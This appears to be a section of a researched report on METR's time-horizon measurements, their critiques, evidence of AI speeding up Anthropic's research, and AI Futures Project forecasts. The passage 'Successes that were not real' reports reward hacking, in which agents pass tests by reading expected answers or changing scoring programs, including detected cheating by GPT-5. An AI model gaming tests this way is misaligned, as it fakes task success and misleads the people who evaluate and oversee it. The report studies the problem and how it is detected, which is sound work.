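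METR (2026) had anticipated this problem in a progress report that February, writing that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that it needed much longer ones. On November 20, 2026, it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons were still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, but models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment.

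### When would agents reach a month of work?

If the doubling time stays constant, the time until agents reach a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current).

A working month is about 167 hours. Mythos Preview, the last model on METR's original chart, had a horizon of 16 hours, so a one-month horizon is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach it after about 12 months, in May 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it after about 24 months, in spring 2028.

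Requiring more reliability also delays the date. The horizon at 80% reliability is 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 5.8 doublings short of a working month, so at the faster rate agents would reach a month in early 2028. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview is wide, but it moves the date by only about nine months. Agents would reach a month in August 2027 if the true horizon in May 2026 was 8.5 hours, or by about November 2026 if it was 55 hours.

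The calculation assumes that the causes of past growth will continue at the same rate and that each doubling is as hard as the last. It also applies only to tasks like METR's. METR counts a task as month-long only if it is one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. Solving 167 separate one-hour mathematics problems would not count, because 167 people could each solve one in an hour.

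The past record doesn't determine the shape of the trend either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several kinds of curve to METR's results. The average forecast for a one-month horizon is September 2028 if growth is steadily exponential, and November 2027 or January 2028, depending on the formula, if growth speeds up. That gap of up to ten months widens to more than two and a half years for a horizon of 125 years. Forecasting models that use METR's trend therefore depend heavily on which shape their designers choose.

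### Too few long tasks

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and longer ones that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence about where it would start to fail. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artifact.

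A shortage of tasks can also distort results in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours, but that the set contained only six such tasks. Most were cybersecurity contests in which the agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AI companies had reason to limit this skill, which criminals could use. A company could also raise its model's horizon considerably by training it on such contests, even if the model improved at little else.

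These problems make any single estimate doubtful, especially for the newest model. They affect the trend less, because it depends on many models over several years. The longer tasks in the November update should also help, although timing people on such tasks is expensive and each task needs several attempts.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus raises a different objection to the excitement about Mythos Preview. He argues that the model was too capable for METR's tasks only when measured at a 50% success rate, and that the tasks left plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right, and 50% is a low bar for many practical purposes. A model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus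 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the result. This reply supports using the 50% horizon to measure the speed of progress, but not treating a 16-hour horizon as the length of task that someone could safely hand to an agent.

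### How reliable are the human times?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR bases its results on a very small group of testers who are mostly its own peers. About four people attempted each task. For 29% of tasks, METR could not get a valid time from them, often because too few succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate or a similar substitute.

METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It concedes that its times are probably too long, because the testers lacked the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

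If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. For example, if experienced employees needed only half as long as the testers, the horizon of Mythos Preview would fall from 16 hours to 8, and every earlier model's horizon would also halve. Agents would then reach any given task length one doubling later, which at the recent pace is a delay of less than four months.

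The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) used METR's data to test how errors in the human task times affect the results, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. An error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

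The analysis could not rule out one bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, the longest tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical professional. Recent horizons would then be too low compared with earlier ones, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. The bias could also run the other way, in which case true growth would be slower.

Random errors in the human times flatten the fitted curve, because they mix easier and harder tasks at the same recorded length. In a March note, METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The same correction might raise the 80% horizons by about 20%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would make up for a 30% reduction in under two months.

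### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program has to be able to score them, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. They involve no cooperation or competition with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few. METR listed these differences from real work in its original paper. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

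METR's tasks are checkable by design, which may affect the trend in time horizons as well as their level, because reinforcement learning may be improving models fastest at this kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. The measure hardly works for some kinds of task, such as video understanding, where the time people needed was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed.

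For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the midpoints of these ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, far below the 16 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview in May.

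Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's greatly exaggerate what agents can do, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. The gap is real, but some of it arises because METR and OpenAI measure time differently. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take one of METR's testers a day, because the researcher already knows the code and the purpose of the experiment. The same agent would therefore have a shorter time horizon on OpenAI's scale.

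OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. The rough curves above imply a doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the trend METR first reported. At those two rates, the gap between the horizons would nearly double each year. Starting from two hours in October 2026, agents at OpenAI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month in spring 2029, about two years later than in the calculation from METR's figures. Each curve rests on only two points, so this date is very uncertain, but the two-year difference shows how much a forecast depends on the kind of task.

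### Successes that were not real

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answers in a file or changing the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

METR looks for reward hacks before it publishes a horizon. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review to decide whether to change the scores. This should remove the obvious cases, but a missed hack still counts as a success and makes the agent's measured horizon too long. If newer models cheat more often or hide it better, some of the measured growth would be false. The review also involves judgment, since it isn't always clear whether an agent has cheated or has found a shortcut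 that the task's designers should have ruled out.

### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises by the same amount whenever the human time, t, doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with f(log₂(t)), where f is a flexible curve that can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others. They estimated each task's difficulty, each model's ability and the shape of f together, from the models' successes and failures.

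Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A 20-minute task was only slightly harder for the models than a 3-minute one. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When they tested the new formula on tasks they had not used to fit it, it gave better predictions than METR's type of formula on all 12 of their measures. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

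METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate curve to each model, and its predictions did not improve. Nguyen and Fithian think their own predictions improved because all the models shared one curve.

Their result does not undermine the trend, and they do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of the models' abilities without converting them to hours, the points almost matched METR's chart. METR's straight line may be a good record of how quickly the models' general software ability has grown, even where its conversion into human time is wrong. The newest models are well past the flat region, so the error affects them less than it affects models from 2023 and 2024.

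The result casts more doubt on the forecast of a one-month horizon. The longest task in the data took people about 30 hours, and a working month is more than five times as long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily beyond the tasks they studied. If difficulty levels off again over some range of task lengths, agents could move from week-long to month-long tasks very quickly. If it rises steeply instead, for example because long projects require agents to remember and revise decisions made weeks earlier, the horizon could grow more slowly even while the models improve as fast as before.

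## Are agents speeding up AI research itself?

Agents are speeding up AI research a good deal in at least one leading company, although they can't yet do the most important parts of it alone. METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had up to October 2025, and that AI was probably the main cause. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence secret. In separate tests, agents working alone on open-ended questions managed the engineering but not the research.

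### The feedback loop

The builder claim depends on a loop. Agents write the code for an experiment, run it, analyse the results and suggest what to try next, which helps a company produce a better model sooner. Agents built on that model are better too, and do more of the work on the next one. If the loop ran without people, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement.

Even if agents speed up AI research, progress may not keep accelerating, because researchers tend to try the easiest ideas first and each improvement may take more work than the last. Suppose each generation of models makes research *a* times as fast, while the next improvement of the same size takes *b* times as much work. The time between generations is then multiplied by *b*/*a*. If the first generation takes six months, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1.2, the second takes 4.8 months and the third 3.8. If *b* is 1.8 instead,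 the second takes 7.2 months and the third 8.6, even though the agents keep improving.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a split between people who expected using AI to build AI to lead to full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who saw AI as one more software tool for researchers. There was little evidence at the time about how much agents helped.

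### Why a company speeds up less than its engineers

Suppose an experiment takes ten days: five to write the code, four to train a model and one to interpret the result and decide what to do next. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the experiment takes 5.5 days, so the work goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the work would only be twice as fast. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

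1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

A researcher can prepare a second experiment while the first one runs, which the formula ignores. But researchers also have to share the company's chips. A common formula in economics allows for this by making progress depend on both labour, L, and computing power, C:

progress ∝ L^a · C^(1−a).

If C stays the same and a is 0.28, a 12-fold increase in effective labour only doubles progress. Progress also depends on the direction of the research, since ten quick experiments on a bad idea may produce nothing of value.

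The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls at Anthropic in which staff voted with emoji. In October 2026, they reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work on average, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered them with little thought and because an individual's speedup differs from the company's. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them.

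Counts of code are a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* states that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This conclusion could follow from a simple model in which research output is proportional to code^c · other^(1−c), where c is the share of time that coding used to take and "other" is everything else researchers do. If c was one third, eight times as much code produces twice as much research. If c was one half, it produces 2.8 times as much. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before.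 If agents need twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the lower estimate falls from 2 to 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

### What happened when METR ran experiments

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up experienced developers. It had 16 of them work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

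That result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the tools were early and the developers knew their code unusually well. But it is a good reason to distrust self-reports, including Anthropic's polls, because the developers had just finished the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped.

METR began a second trial later in 2025, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most. If a developer submits a small repair that takes an hour with or without AI, but holds back a feature that takes two hours with AI and ten without it, the trial records no speed-up. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less,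 but both results were compatible with no effect. In early 2026 METR thought that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year before, but considered the data too unreliable to measure by how much.

A newer design avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November 30, randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models. Participants each had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tuned a model (gave an existing model further training). People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

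This measures the advantage of one model over another, so the uplift compared with no AI could be much larger. But a program's running time is easy to measure, and agents do best on tasks with a clear score. The better model might be less help to someone who had to decide which program was worth speeding up.

### METR's study of Anthropic

No trial of this kind can show how fast a whole company is progressing. To assess that, METR reviewed Anthropic's records and held about 15 interviews between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The records included benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

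The main public evidence is a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's index, AECI, is its own version of one designed by the research group Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's index, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where k is higher for benchmarks on which scores rise more sharply with ability. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, even if two models never took the same test. It also means that the scale can continue upwards after models reach the maximum score on the older benchmarks.

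METR found that the AECI index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's previous estimate of 1.7 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

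The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. If the newest benchmarks are easier than assumed, the index overstates the newest models' gains and therefore the speed-up. METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and got estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

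The estimate also depends on which models are included. With all developers' models, it was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

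METR considered the index alongside other evidence, including some it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result went against METR's own expectations. It led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner.

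The limit to "well-specified tasks" is important because the index mostly contains tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on those. Progress on vaguer work may not have doubled. METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and that the index has sometimes understated the growth of models' real-world effects.

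### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Anthropic might have sped up for reasons unrelated to agents. The most obvious is computing power, since models trained with more of it are usually better. METR is confident that this was not the cause. Anthropic's computing power for training was growing, but no faster than before.

Other causes are harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI's share has since grown. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

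That 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's own staff could not agree on a figure. The interviews do suggest how AI might have had such an effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. The ten-day example describes the same kind of gain, and if coding had taken up half the time, speeding it up would roughly double output. None of this proves that AI was the cause, because a company that hired many good engineers would also try more ideas.

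### What Anthropic kept secret

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and which conclusions depended on the missing material. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

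Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, since METR is worried about the speed of progress. But the redactions still prevent outsiders from testing the 80% figure, which depends more on the hidden evidence than the index does.

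METR took no payment for the study but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, beyond which the company commits to stronger safeguards. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed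 that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position on November 10, when it declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The filing broadly agrees with METR, but it doesn't include the measurements behind its conclusion. On November 5, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks.

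### Can agents do research on their own?

METR found that AI working without human help was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

Tests of agents working alone have mostly used narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, which leave out the difficulty of deciding what would count as a good answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on a study by Kirgis and colleagues, says that agents have made progress on many of these tasks over the past year, and that this led some people to speculate that recursive self-improvement was near.

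Some researchers have submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences, but reviewers there are overworked and often inconsistent. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the people who had written the papers judged both pieces of work and rejected them.

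Two papers are a very small sample. Researchers who have spent months on a question may judge an answer too harshly if it differs from theirs, but they are also unusually well placed to notice a shallow answer. The result agrees with what METR found at Anthropic.

Agents have done better where the goal is fixed and every improvement is measurable. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that by early 2026, participants had credited AI systems with helping to make four recent improvements. The essay contrasts these with deeper contributions by people, such as Muon, a new training method that cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. It also describes an AI system whose code for a part of AlphaFold ran over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who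 set that task found that the AI had used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries but carried it out better.

### How agents can help a great deal and still fail alone

Agents could double a company's rate of progress and still be unable to complete a research project alone. By Amdahl's law, research would be twice as fast if agents did half of the work instantly, and 20 times as fast if they did 95% of it instantly. In both cases, an agent working alone would fail at any project that needed the part agents can't do.

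For now, that part seems to include choosing a promising question, recognising when a result is too weak to matter and abandoning an approach that isn't working. These decisions may take little of a researcher's time, but a mistake in one can waste the rest of it. An experienced researcher reading an agent's early results might notice such a mistake in ten minutes and have the agent try something else. A company that uses agents as assistants has such researchers, so it can benefit from the engineering without relying on the agents' judgment.

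The tests of autonomy also used different models from the ones METR studied. Anthropic's researchers were using unreleased models that were more capable than the public ones and might have done better on the tests. But METR's interviews covered the use of those models too, and the researchers still used them mainly as assistants.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each one. Tracking these ratings over time could show whether agents are taking over new kinds of work or only getting faster at coding. The distinction matters because the last tasks to be automated have the largest effect. By Amdahl's law, automating half of the work makes research twice as fast, and raising that share to three quarters doubles the speed again.

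The need to wait for experiments limits how much agents can speed up AI research. An agent can't shorten a training run just by being good at research, though it may find ways to make training more efficient. METR found no evidence that shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the 11 weeks as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

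## What do forecasting models built on agents' progress predict?

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. On November 10, 2026, its forecasters predicted that AI that could fully automate AI research would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo had expected full automation of AI research around the end of 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had expected it around 2030. The forecasts moved earlier mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic.

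### From agents to dates

The group forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if the AI had to work without humans and the humans without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's definition of AGI, equals or beats the leading specialists in almost every kind of mental work. AC and SAR are defined by what a company would choose if it had to, so a company could reach either without dismissing anyone.

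The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) links the milestones through effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A training method that gives the same result with half the computing power doubles effective compute. More effective compute makes AI more capable, which speeds up research on software.

Until AC arrives, AI contributes mostly by writing the code for experiments. After that, faster coding helps less and less because the company has limited computing power for experiments. Progress then depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. SAR arrives when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

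If AI's research taste then improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI's capabilities takes less time than the last, even without additional chips. Otherwise, further progress requires more computing power. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a range of dates. Some of the values come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. In December, for example, Lifland moved the median for AC from late 2030 to mid 2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

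### Why the group added two measures

The model requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to count as an AC. At first, the group chose the METR time horizon that an AC would need and extended the trend until agents reached it. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update describes two serious weaknesses of this method. Nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate.

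A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours in May 2026. That April, Kokotajlo had guessed that an AC needed an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours, and that the horizon was doubling every four months. At that rate, agents would need 9.3 doublings, or 37 months, and would reach a one-year horizon in June 2029. Kokotajlo's previous guess, that an AC needed a three-year horizon, would add six months. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach a one-year horizon after 25 months, in June 2028.

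In August the group therefore added revenue and coding uplift (the uplift for software engineers at leading AI companies) as alternative ways to locate AC. The forecasters gave coding uplift the most weight because they find it easier to say what uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon it would have, although time horizons are easier to measure.

Revenue is a less direct measure. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points that models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and models were gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. They expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so it can change for reasons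 unrelated to what agents can do.

### A forecast from coding uplift

The group's simplest uplift model needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model follows the amount above 1 and assumes that this amount doubles at regular intervals. The time until AC is then

months = doubling time × log₂((U_AC − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1)),

where U_now is the present uplift and U_AC is the uplift that an AC would provide.

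Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for AC. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which last 21 months and give a date of about May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Date of AC |
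|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 for AC | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift makes little difference to the forecast, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. This insensitivity is the model's main advantage over time horizons. The doubling time and the present uplift matter much more, and both depend heavily on what engineers say about their own work.

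The table's present uplift of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04 is the low end of METR's second trial with software developers, which probably understated the benefit. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between them. He also took into account a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that AI was making AI research staff as a whole 1.7 times as productive.

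To estimate the doubling time, the group compared the April survey with one from seven months earlier, in which Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25. The amount above 1 had risen from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview, the model in the April survey, was unusually good for its date, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

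The group concedes that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the bias has been increasing. The two surveys are hard to compare because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the later one is a geometric mean. The result is also very sensitive to the earlier figure, because that figure is so close to 1. If the true uplift at the time of the earlier survey was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the amount above 1 grew sixfold instead of twelvefold, and the uncorrected doubling time was 2.7 months.

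In the full model, the doubling time gets shorter as AI becomes able to do the last coding tasks that still need people, and longer if the supply of chips or researchers grows more slowly.

### Five forecasts in 20 months

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates its coding and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. There are two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication, the forecasters still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC, was 2030. FutureSearch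 (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the group's own forecasters did.

The December 2025 model forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. The delay came more from a change in the model than from new evidence. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was 2032. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticised newspaper reports of the change for substantial errors. Some press reports from autumn 2026 still gave a date of 2034, which later revisions had replaced.

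By April, progress had been faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC to mid 2028 and Lifland's to mid 2030. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. METR's new set of tasks had shown faster growth, and recent models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

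The August update brought the dates forward only slightly. Estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The group also clarified that its forecasts were for development that goes as fast as the technology allows.

In the November update, the forecasters' medians for SAR, the complete automation of AI research, ranged from May to November 2027. These dates are earlier than the median Kokotajlo gave in April for the automation of coding alone.

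### What changed in November

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In the August model, the chance of so large a speedup by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which produced the fastest progress. The speedup was also about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

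A company needs a 6.7-fold increase in its researchers' effective labour to speed up its overall progress 1.7 times, according to the formula in which a 12-fold increase doubles progress.

The forecasters then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
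| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid 2028 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The simple extensions in the first four rows may give dates that are too late, because they leave out the further acceleration that automation would cause. The February date includes that acceleration. To get it, the forecasters kept the full model's existing settings and used only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date became later, because the runs that met both conditions had slower growth.

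With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 had predicted what METR reported, so the February date depends on a small and unusual group of runs. Discarding the other runs is a reasonable way to update the forecast if the model is basically right, but the mismatch could also mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion.

### How far to trust the forecasts

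*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for the group to measure how closely events were following it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. In the scenario, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence begins in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that advance would begin after about 32 months, around the end of 2027. At 75%, it would begin in about August 2027.

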